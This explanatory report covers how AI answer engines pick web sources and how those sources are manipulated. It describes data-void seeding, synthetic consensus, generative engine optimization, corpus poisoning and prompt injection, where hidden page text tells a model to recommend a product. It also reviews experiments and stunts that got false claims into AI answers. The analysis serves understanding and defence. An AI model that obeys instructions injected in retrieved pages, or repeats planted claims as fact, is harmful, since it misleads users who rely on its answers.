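# Trust and adversarial robustness in the web sources used by AI answer engines

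## How an AI answer engine uses web pages, and two assumptions about the web

An AI answer engine searches the web and writes an answer with citations, whereas an ordinary search engine returns only a list of links. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of many Google results pages. Google says that more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

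These products rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. In some products, the model does more of the searching itself. A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again before it answers. A deep-research agent is a search agent that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with sources.

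AI answer engines search a web where anyone can publish, and some people publish pages to change the engines' answers. Whether they succeed depends on how a page gets into an answer and on what the engine's designers have assumed about the pages it uses.

### From a question to a cited answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds. A model writes several related queries, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", and the engine runs them at the same time. ChatGPT also searches in rounds. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a question about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 might first become a short keyword query, then a narrower one about a single compound. The queries can also be based partly on the user's location and saved memories.

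Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet through the engines' programming interfaces. The small OpenAI model they tested wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. In 28% of its queries, it added a brand the user had not mentioned. When they asked the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7%. So a page's author can't know the exact query in advance but can guess its meaning, and a well-known brand may get into the query with no effort from anyone. Users rarely see these queries, but Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that ChatGPT's interface revealed detailed internal queries. They reported this to OpenAI as a vulnerability because an attacker could write pages to match the queries.

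Next, the engine retrieves pages. The basic requirements are easy to meet. Google asks, among other things, that the page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short text under a search result. OpenAI asks site owners to let its crawler in. Getting retrieved for a particular question is harder, and it matters more than any later step. In tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, and all 22,315 addresses it cited were among those its own searches had returned.

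Page authors have some influence over this step. Among pages of the same website, a paragraph that matched users' questions one standard deviation better was associated with 15.5% more citations. Blocks of frequently asked questions and special markup, which consultants often recommend, made no reliable difference. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, compared with 32% for how often and how high the engine had retrieved the page. Much of the ranking depends on signals that outsiders don't observe, which makes it harder for researchers to study and presumably harder for attackers to manipulate.

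What the user loses here is the list of candidates, and an ordinary search will not bring it back. For ChatGPT's own queries, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Even within Google, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first-page results beside them. (The cited domains were, on average, more credible than those results, so a separate selection is not necessarily a worse one.)

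A reranker then reorders the retrieved pages and passes a few to the language model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring pages for relevance and credibility. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of that gap comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in rotated orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini model showed no such effect. A page that turned up in more than one search had 10.8 times the odds of being cited, so an author can gain by covering several sides of a topic. Readers can scroll to the twelfth page in a list of links, but an AI answer gives them no sign that it exists.

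The model may now read whole pages or only the snippets. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested both arrangements in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. The difference matters to anyone who can add a sentence to a page, because that sentence may be a large part of a snippet but only a tiny part of a full forum thread. A snippet also omits much of what a person who opened the thread would see, such as the date, the jokes around the advice and the replies objecting to it. The user of an answer engine generally sees neither the snippet nor the thread.

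The model then writes its answer from the pages and from what it learned in training. Of the brands ChatGPT brought up unprompted, 46% had no support in any cited page. A page can sway the answer more when the model has learned less about the subject. In a market of small software vendors that were barely known to the model, the odds that an answer named a vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For large internet providers, they were 4.2 times as high. A planted claim is therefore more likely to work on an obscure subject. Users also most need warning signs on such subjects, but a fluent paragraph hides the ones that Guerra and colleagues point to on an ordinary results page, such as an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source.

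Citations are supposed to make up for the loss, since the reader can open the source and check. OpenAI advises users to do this and warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, mostly because the pages did not address the point.

Few people check the cited sources, though. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. At the time, Google highlighted at most three sources on a desktop screen, and a phone might show none until the user asked for more. That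 study could not show cause and effect, but a later experiment by Agarwal and Sen could. They recruited more than 1,000 people and removed the overviews at random for some of them, as they explain in ProMarket. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that the overviews cut clicks to other sites by about 39.8% and left users no more satisfied. Searches that ended without any click were 34.5% more common among people who kept the overviews.

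So most of the judging of sources that users once did, well or badly, now happens inside the engine.

### The noise model, and when a majority is right

To judge sources, an engine needs some idea of how errors get onto web pages. The noise model is the assumption that these errors are accidental and largely independent of one another and of the question asked, as when a shop forgets to update a price or a blogger misremembers a date. If so, corroboration works well as a rule, because independent mistakes seldom match.

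The arithmetic is old; the Marquis de Condorcet published the reasoning in 1785, about juries. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Five mediocre sources together do clearly better than any one of them. Eleven such sources would reach about 92%.

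If an attacker fills two of the five places with pages that give the same wrong answer, the majority is right only if all three remaining sources are right. The chance of that is 0.7³, or 34%. With three planted pages, the majority is always wrong, however accurate the other two sources are. With just one planted page, the majority has a 65% chance of being right, which is worse than the 70% chance for a single honest source.

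Reading more pages does not make the majority more reliable if the attacker plants proportionally more of them. With four planted pages out of eleven, the majority is right 33% of the time, about as bad as with two out of five. In a very large pool, the majority is likely to be wrong once planted pages exceed two sevenths of the total, roughly 29%, because the honest pages that are right then make up less than half. Accuracy depends on the number of sources under the noise model, but under attack it depends on the attacker's share of them, and an engine that cites three pages gives the attacker few places to fill.

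Engines don't literally count votes, and a yes-or-no question somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because every honest mistake supports the planted answer. On an open question, honest mistakes would be spread across different wrong answers. If no two of them matched, the truth would still win outright against two planted pages only 34% of the time, but it would tie another 44% of the time. Weighting sources, by rank for example, changes these figures and also gives attackers more reason to capture the heavily weighted places.

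### Glue on pizza: a failure with no attacker

In May 2024, shortly after Google brought AI Overviews to all US users, some people who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza got an overview suggesting "non-toxic glue". 404 Media reported that the advice came from a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Another overview included the claim that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* quotes a Google spokesperson who called such answers "isolated examples".

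In a fuller account, the blog post *AI Overviews*, Google attributed the glue answer to sarcastic or trolling content from discussion forums. The rock answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few pages treated the question seriously. Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, which included limiting satire and humor, improving its detection of nonsensical questions, and restricting user-generated content (UGC) in answers where it could mislead. UGC means posts, comments and edits that ordinary account holders can publish, as on Reddit or Wikipedia.

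These fixes were sensible for accidental errors. The person who posted the pizza joke was not trying to get it into an AI answer, had nothing to gain if people followed it, and did not rewrite the post when Google changed its filters.

Even so, the affair already fits the noise model poorly. Some weeks later AI Overviews was giving the glue advice again, and 9to5Google reported that it was now drawing on news articles about the original mistake. Fortune (2024) also described the recurrence. Without anyone planning it, several reputable outlets had repeated the words of a single joke, so counting pages would have shown plenty of agreement but no independent evidence.

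Someone who wants an answer engine to retrieve their page can design it for that purpose. They can use the question as the title, answer it directly in a paragraph, and keep the tone sober so that a satire filter doesn't remove the page. They can also choose a question that few other pages compete to answer, put the same claim on other sites, and check the engine's answer the next morning and try again. Errors then concentrate on the questions where somebody profits from them, contrary to the assumption in the noise model.

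### What an attacker can do

Security researchers replace the noise model with a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. Threat models for answer engines often assume an attacker with modest abilities. Liu and colleagues, for example, consider a publisher who can register accounts and post through the normal forms but has no access to the engine's index, ranking or model. An attacker with limits like these has roughly four options, which weaken different parts of the case for corroboration.

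The simplest attack is to publish a falsehood. Pages or posts published for an answer engine to find and use are called seeded content, and a single one may be enough if it has no competition. This makes data voids, search topics with little or no reliable content, attractive to attackers. Guerra and colleagues give the example of an invented supplement, "Ulvexa". A parent who asks whether it is safe for a child can get an answer only from the people who made up the name. Data voids can also arise by accident, as in the rocks example, or from breaking news. Guerra and colleagues work with five known ways of creating or exploiting them.

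Where other pages do exist, the attacker can fake agreement by publishing several pages that look independent but support the same claim. This is called synthetic consensus, and the case where two or three pages in five are planted is an example. An engine that gives more weight to corroborated claims will give more weight to the planted claim.

An attacker can also rewrite a true page so that the engine prefers it to equally good ones. Fact-checking is unlikely to catch this, because the page is true even when it displaces a better one. Such rewriting is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that answer engines cite or use it. GEO can be honest or manipulative, and the techniques overlap. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) observes that helpful rewrites and attacks both work by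 changing the text the engine takes in. Martinez proposes distinguishing them by truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions.

An attacker's remaining option is prompt injection, which means putting text in a retrieved page that the model treats as an instruction instead of as information. For example, a line invisible to human readers might tell the model to recommend a certain product. Models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's request and the page as text in the same input. Corroboration does not protect against it, because the planted text is not evidence for anything and one page may be enough.

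Corpus poisoning, a broader term that covers several of these methods, means adding or altering documents in the collection a system retrieves from in order to change its answers. Early work usually assumed that the attacker could write to a closed database, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov consider often unrealistic. The difficulty of gaining write access largely disappears on the open web, where an attacker can comment on a popular thread and so alter a page that engines already retrieve.

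### Retrieved, cited, used, endorsed

A herbicide seller might plant a page for the lawn question. The engine may retrieve the page but leave it out of the answer. It may cite the page beside a harmless sentence about mowing. It may use the page, repeating the seller's claims with or without a link. Or it may endorse the product, meaning that the engine's own answer recommends or asserts what the planted page claims. An answer can also cite the page to warn against it, which would count as a success for the seller if success were measured by citations.

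An engine can cite many pages that each seem to have little influence on its answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compared three engines on 602 prompts and scored how much each cited page seemed to shape the answer, from 0 to 1, by its position, repetition and overlap in wording. Perplexity cited about 16 pages per prompt and ChatGPT about 7, but the average score was 0.06 for Perplexity's pages and 0.27 for ChatGPT's. The score measures resemblance, so it can't prove that the model relied on a page, but the results suggest that a planted citation has more influence in an answer with few citations.

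Researchers count success at different points along this path. Guerra and colleagues count it whenever the attacker's content, or just a link to it, appears in the answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov record separately whether the altered text reached the agent, whether the report cited the page and whether it named the attacker's product. In their experiments, the agents never named the product without having received the altered text, so the attack's overall success rate is the rate at which the text reaches the agent multiplied by the rate at which the agent then names the product. If the text reaches the agent in 60% of runs and the agent names the product in half of those, the attack works in 30% of runs. Many GEO experiments measure only the second rate because they give the model the page directly. Martinez cautions that a high chance of citation after retrieval does not make up for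 a low chance of retrieval.

Security papers usually lead with the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the stated goal. Each study defines that goal for itself, so a 30% rate is much worse for the person with the weedy lawn if success required the answer to recommend the product than if a link alone counted.

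## The invented hot dog contest and Google's spam rules

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He wrote that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology reporters, and he ranked them by their results at a 2026 championship in South Dakota that never took place. He put himself first, with seven and a half hot dogs. The rest of the list mixed invented people with real colleagues who had let him use their names.

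Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Gemini reproduced his text almost word for word in its own app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, though it may not have found the page yet.

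Germain had no access to any engine and hid nothing in the page. He had picked a data void. Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line, so his article had no competition. Under the noise model, nothing about the article looks wrong, since many true but obscure facts also have a single source. Someone who reached the article through a link would at least see that the champion owned the website, but that clue is lost when the engine states the ranking without attributing it to him.

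Germain tried the same thing with a page about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for them, and the AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen, a Portland officer Germain had invented, who directed traffic with hoops.

Neither stunt gives a success rate, because Germain chose topics where he expected to win and nobody counted the attempts. Guerra and colleagues did measure rates for empty topics in a controlled experiment. Germain also found businesses doing the same thing to promote themselves. A brand of cannabis gummies had got an AI answer to say its products had no side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey, and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, drew on press releases promoting the companies they ranked highest.

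### Later attempts

The hot dog claim later disappeared from some answers. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview no longer named any. When prodded, it mentioned a misinformation case but did not name Germain. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of famous tech reporters. Asked for real data, it called Germain's title fake news and linked to his page and his posts about the experiment. However, The Donut's newsletter item *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (February 24, 2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. The date or the wording of the question could explain the difference.

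The companies may have blocked the hot dog page by hand. It seems at least as likely that news coverage of the stunt gave the engines other information to draw on, since both mentioned that coverage when they rejected the claim. The hula-hooping page had attracted less attention and was still working when Pierre-Louis looked. Either way, the fix addressed only one false claim, and the same method could still be used for others.

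Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain by publishing a page that said she had won a later contest, but the engine still named him as champion. Germain thinks he had an advantage because a few blogs and his own BBC article had repeated his claim, even though the article said it was untrue. If so, the engine treated a debunking as support, much as AI Overviews had done with news stories about glue on pizza. The first page on a topic that nobody else has covered is hard to displace, even with a later page that is accurate.

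### A paperweight company with three false histories

Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, had already tested a harder case, in which the engines had several accounts to choose from. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei and built its website in about an hour. (The article recommends Ahrefs' own products for monitoring a brand, so the company has something to gain if marketers are alarmed.)

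He had the chatbot Grok write 56 questions about the brand. Most falsely assumed something about it, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights or that the company was facing a backlash over a defective batch. He first put the questions to eight AI products while only the company's website was online.

Then he added a page of official denials to the website, including "We have never been acquired", and planted three false stories about Xarumei on other sites. A glossy blog claimed it had 23 master artisans in Nova City, California, a place that doesn't exist. A supposed insider on Reddit put the workshop in Seattle and named the founder as Robert Martinez. The last was an "investigation" on Medium, where anyone can publish. It debunked the more obvious lies and then added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

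| Product | With only the company's website | After the denials and the fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | Right on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the denials in 84% of answers; repeated planted claims in under 7% |
| Gemini and Google's AI Mode | Often declined to treat the brand as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories; Gemini repeated planted claims in 37–39% of answers |
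| Perplexity | Failed about 40%, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated planted claims as fact, at a rate similar to Gemini's |
| Grok | Mixed correct answers with invented artisans and rare stones | Combined several fake accounts into confident answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Managed neutral questions but made up details for leading ones | Blended all three fake accounts |
| Claude | Said the brand did not exist and never used the website | Did the same |

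The Medium article was the most effective of the three. When asked about the workshop in Nova City, Gemini correctly replied that the location was fictional, but then said the company was in Portland. Counting sources would not have prevented this, because the three fakes contradicted one another and created no synthetic consensus. The Medium article succeeded on its own by being specific and correcting other pages. Fact-checking is normally a good sign in a source, but an attacker can evidently fake it.

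Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that the test had no true answers for an engine to find. A real brand has years of reviews, links and mentions that show which website belongs to it. Xarumei had none, so its "official" site was one of four sites making claims about a company that did not exist. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading. The official page also repeatedly withheld details such as staff numbers and output, while the fakes supplied them, so the engines may simply have preferred pages that answered the question. The scores are also open to dispute, since Claude's perfect score for skepticism may only mean that it never opened the site, and Perplexity may have sensibly guessed that the user had misspelled Xiaomi.

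The objection is a good reason not to apply the 37–39% figure to a company like Levi's, but it is less convincing as a defense of the engines. The fake sources gave different cities and founders, so an engine that could not identify the right account could still have reported that they conflicted. ChatGPT was given the same questions and the same four sites and mostly relied on the denials, so the test's design did not force the bad answers. Many real questions are also about businesses and products with no history. The models date from late 2025, so the ranking of products in the table is probably out of date.

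### What Google's rule covers

Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". On May 15, 2026, it widened the definition to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and this wording was still in place in late November. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google says it only clarified rules it already enforced.

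A site that breaks the rules faces the usual penalties for search spam, so it may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose what it calls a manual action.

Google's spam rules are much less clear about what counts as manipulating an AI response than about older offenses, which they describe at length and with examples. The new phrase about AI responses has no examples of its own. The older offenses include hidden text, bought links, mass-produced pages and cloaking, which means showing search engines a different page from the one people see. The hot dog article used none of these methods. It was one visible article on its real author's own website, so Google would have to rely on the general words about deceiving users.

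Google (2026) announced a guide to optimizing websites for AI answers in the same month, so trying to appear in them can't itself be the offense. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) observes that nobody outside Google knows where the company draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one. For example, a software company that asks customers to discuss its product on Reddit might be doing either.

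### Demotion with and without competitors

Demoting a bad page helps only if there is a better one to replace it. "Best software" questions usually have plenty of better pages, but marketers have spent the past few years flooding the search results with lists in which a company ranks its own product first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped off Germain, checked how Google treated these lists. She collected AI Overviews for 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026.

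Google showed an AI Overview for 80 of the questions. These answers cited 323 self-promoting lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the list's publisher. Pylon, for instance, named itself the best help desk software. Google cited its list but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which Pylon had included as competitors.

Ray believes that Google had changed how it handles such lists. Her data can't quite establish that, because she has no baseline from before April. The brands Google recommended tended to be well known, with many links and mentions on other sites, so an engine with no special rule against self-promotion might also have chosen them. Still, it makes sense that calling yourself the best doesn't count for much when there is an established alternative.

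If Google moves Germain's page down ten places, it is still the only page that answers the question, so an engine that answers anyway will use it. Removing the page would work, but Google has to find it first, and the claim was in AI answers within a day. The threat of a penalty also matters more to a company that depends on Google for customers than to someone who would lose only a throwaway website that took 20 minutes to make. And if the planted text is a comment on a popular forum, as in the Cornell Tech study that Search Engine Journal discusses, demoting the whole site would punish everyone else who posts there.

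When a topic has only one source, changing the answer would help more than changing how the engine ranks sources. The engine could say that it has found no reliable information, which is roughly what Google's did when Gizmodo asked. It could also attribute the claim ("according to Germain's own website"), so that readers can see where it came from, as they could in a list of links. A rule that discounts praise of the publisher would have stopped the hot dog ranking too, but not the claim about hula-hooping police, since Germain gained nothing from it. Businesses could get around that rule by publishing the praise on another site.

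### Enforcement through 2026

Google appears to have acted against self-promoting lists before it changed the policy. Starting around January 20, 2026, dozens of sites that published them lost search traffic, and Ray examined more than 40. Many had hundreds of these lists, but they also tended to have large amounts of AI-generated text, so it is hard to tell whether Google was penalizing the lists or the text. The newsletter Growth Memo reported the same drop, but it also cites the analytics firm Peec's finding that self-promoting lists had not lost citations in ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot or Google's AI products. A site can apparently fall in search results without AI engines citing it less, at least for a while.

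Four spam updates followed during the year. The June update was the first under the new wording, and Google did not say how it would identify manipulation of AI answers. The August update reportedly targeted mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). At a conference in Europe, Google said it was running more updates because there was so much more new content, and that it was using AI to catch spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). By late October it had also extended its guidelines to a new category of user-generated spam (Montti, 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*). Most of this enforcement seems to be aimed at volume, and one false article is harder to detect than a site with a thousand near-identical lists.

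Ray's follow-up from October is the most direct evidence about the AI answers themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that citations of self-promoting lists had fallen by 38%, and that AI Overviews now left out the publisher in 83% of the answers that cited such a list. That looks like progress on crowded commercial topics, though the figures don't cover topics with a single source. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since she has spent much of the year working with companies that Google had penalized. A count by someone without such a stake would be useful.

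Google's penalties also apply only to Google. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT retrieves mostly different pages, so it may still retrieve a page that Google has demoted as readily as before. OpenAI and Google both told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it, but he does not mention either company describing a specific filter.

Some engines now warn their users. Ray found that when people ask for the best search consultants, Claude often warns that the topic is full of self-promotion, and AI Overviews has made similar remarks about "self-proclaimed experts". These warnings help where the spam is well known, but someone asking about an unfamiliar supplement would probably not get one. Germain thinks the law may eventually push the companies to do more. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects companies from liability for what their users post, but it may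 not protect them when their engine writes the false statement itself.

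## An experiment with topics the web says nothing about

In October 2026, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi published a controlled experiment, which can give a success rate where Germain's stunts could not. They made up 56 claims that the web had nothing on, published one page about each, and questioned three AI products. The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers.

### Where data voids come from

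Michael Golebiewski, who works on Microsoft's Bing search engine, coined the term "data void" in 2018. Many voids are harmless. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) describe searching for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, and finding mostly pages that weather and property services generate for every town in the country. Anyone could have put a new page about the town near the top of the results, but very few people search for it.

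*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019), a later version of the report, listed five kinds of void, and Guerra and colleagues turned each into an attack strategy.

When news breaks, people start searching for a name before journalists have written much about it. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit used the first hours to blame the anti-fascist movement Antifa. The experiment included a less harmful example, a page explaining why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. An attacker can also coin a term, so that the only pages about it are the attacker's own. One term invented for the experiment was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are supposedly switched off.

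Outdated terms leave a gap because writers drop an old word sooner than searchers do. One page linked "dropsy", an old name for swelling caused by excess fluid, to the marketing of low-sodium meal kits. Fragmented concepts are familiar things under unfamiliar names, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, and the unfamiliar name can lead a searcher to a separate set of pages. Problematic queries are loaded questions about something that reputable sources have never bothered to deny, such as why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

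### How the experiment worked

Two of the researchers drafted 90 ideas in business, health, law, politics and technology. Their colleagues asked ChatGPT for everything it could find on each, then dropped those that already had coverage or might harm someone who came across the page, which left 56. ChatGPT then wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long and in the style of a professional publication. Every page contained invented names or findings, so the researchers could tell if an engine had used its content without linking to it.

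The researchers put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and had links from other sites (high visibility). They put another 21 on new GitHub Pages sites, which they submitted to Google by hand (medium visibility). They put the last 15 on similar new sites that they left for search engines to discover (low visibility).

Twenty-five days after the launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, and collected 504 answers. The whole study cost $1,080.

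The successes were 144 citations, 5 uncited uses and 7 bare listings. Citations with a warning also counted as successes, so the 31% does not measure how often the answer engines endorsed a source.

### Where the page sits matters most

The table shows the results for the two factors that clearly mattered. Each row's odds are relative to the average for its group, adjusted for the other factors.

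| | Answers with planted content | Odds relative to the group average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High visibility | 101 of 180 (56%) | 17.5 (12.3–25.0) |
| Medium visibility | 55 of 189 (29%) | 3.4 (2.4–5.0) |
| Low visibility | 0 of 135 | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) |
| Breaking news | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.6 (1.6–8.2) |
| New terms | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.2 (0.8–1.8) |
| Outdated terms | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
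| Fragmented concepts | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.7 (0.5–1.1) |
| Problematic queries | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) |

Excluding the low-visibility pages, the success rate was 42.3%. The engines probably never found those pages, so their perfect record on them is little evidence of good judgment. An attacker can get around this for free by submitting the page's address to Google.

Established sites have long had an advantage in search. Nieman Lab (2019) describes a contest to rank first for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine", in which search specialists resented a well-known blogger, Anil Dash, for relying on his existing reputation. But the experiment doesn't show why the older domain was so effective. The effects of its age, links and automatic indexing can't be separated, and a single domain may have had other peculiarities.

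Visibility also affected the engines differently. Gemini repeated or linked to planted content in 78% of answers about the high-visibility pages but only 14% for medium visibility. The figures were 38% and 43% for ChatGPT, and 52% and 30% for Sonar Pro. Gemini searches through Google, which may give more weight to a domain's history, though nobody tested this. For a page on an established site, switching from Gemini to ChatGPT would have cut the success rate by about half. Averaged over all the pages, however, the three engines' rates are almost the same (33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others), and the paper concludes that users can't protect themselves much by switching. Its statistical model had no term for the combination of engine and visibility, so it could not detect the difference.

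The strong result for breaking news also calls for caution. Real breaking-news voids close within hours or days, once reporters cover the story, but the researchers collected answers after 25 days, and no reporter was going to write about the red aircraft. They tested an odd claim attached to a recent event, which differs somewhat from a race to publish first. The one page tied to a heavily covered story, about the Epstein files, succeeded in only one of nine answers.

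Problematic queries did worst, perhaps because loaded questions make the models more cautious. The results for individual topics fit that guess fairly well. The page about 5G towers never appeared in an answer, even though it was on the old domain. Another page on that domain, which claimed that companies set marketing budgets by how excited their teams are, appeared in eight of nine answers.

Differences between topics accounted for about 37% of the variation that the measured factors did not explain, so ten or twelve topics per strategy is a small sample. The published intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them with mean-field variational inference, which tends to understate uncertainty. The large effect of visibility would remain clear with wider intervals, but the order of the middle three strategies might not.

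### What the sample could not rule out

Page style made no detectable difference on these topics. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of the planted pages accurate technical terms, statistics, source links, an early summary and safety advice, and left all five out of the other ten. In their preliminary test on ordinary hard search questions, by contrast, pages with accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval by ChatGPT, and pages with statistics 2.1 times. The difference between the two results makes sense if style mainly helps a page beat its competitors, since the planted pages had hardly any.

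Ten pages is a small sample, though. The paper's equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to set aside, rule out a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the average of the two groups. On the scale the model uses, the difference between the groups is twice each group's difference from that average. When the groups are compared directly, the features could have halved the odds of success or raised them by almost 40%, and the true range is probably wider.

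Tone had a modest effect at most. Planted content appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to skeptical ones. The odds for skeptical questions were 0.77 times the average, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.06, so a skeptical tone may well have reduced planted content a little. For both tone and engine, the tests again rule out a doubling or halving relative to the average, but not smaller effects.

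The user's wording could also help the attacker. The attack's success rate rose from 31% with neutral questions to 39% when the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each question, and to 34% when they instead asked the engine to prioritize newer discussions.

### Warnings in the answers

Of the 149 answers that used or cited planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. ChatGPT and Sonar Pro warned in about a third of these cases and Gemini in 18%.

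The question's tone mattered more here. The engines added a warning to 41% of such answers when the question was skeptical, but only 16% when it was neutral. Guerra and colleagues describe skepticism as weak protection. This is true of keeping the planted page out, but skepticism looks more useful for keeping people from being misled. Their counts imply that neutral questions led to planted content with no warning 25% of the time, and skeptical questions 15% of the time. Still, people shouldn't have to sound doubtful to be protected, and most people asking about a supplement or an air show won't think to do so.

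The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show whether the warnings would have changed anyone's mind. It also had no real new topics for comparison, so an engine that warned about every obscure topic would have scored well.

### The assumption that users already know the term

Every question in the experiment contained the attacker's term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that something has led the user to it, perhaps a post in a parents' forum urging people to look up a miracle supplement. They call this priming and leave it out of the experiment. The 31% is therefore the attack's success rate when someone asks such a question, and they don't estimate how many people would ask one. If a parent asked which supplements are safe for children, the search would return thousands of competing pages, and the planted page would probably have no effect.

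This applies to the breaking-news pages too. People searched for Sutherland Springs because of the news, and that search alone exposed them to the false claims. But in the experiment, the user asked why so many small aircraft at the air show were painted red, and somebody had to give them that idea first.

People share links to searches on a large scale, but these links seem to lead to data voids fairly rarely. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million different queries that people had shared on social media as links to search results. When the researchers ran these queries on Google, their model classified 0.44% to 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, depending on the date. They did not measure how many people followed the links.

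Priming seriously limits any claim about how much harm these attacks do across the population, but it is less reassuring for an individual. A company selling a dubious supplement has to advertise its name anyway, and a careful customer who sees the advertisement may ask an answer engine about the product before buying and be misled by the attack.

The study also used only one page per topic, so its rates may be lower than a campaign with several pages would achieve. It included no matching topics with good coverage, so it doesn't show how much the void contributed. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes another experiment, in which posts about an invented concept quickly reached AI search answers while posts on other topics mostly did not.

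### Declining to answer

An engine could refuse to answer when it finds only one unfamiliar page, which would have stopped many of the successful attacks. Models already do something like this when they find nothing. Before the planted pages went live, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 topics. It denied the claim or the term in 17 cases and related the question to something real in the other six.

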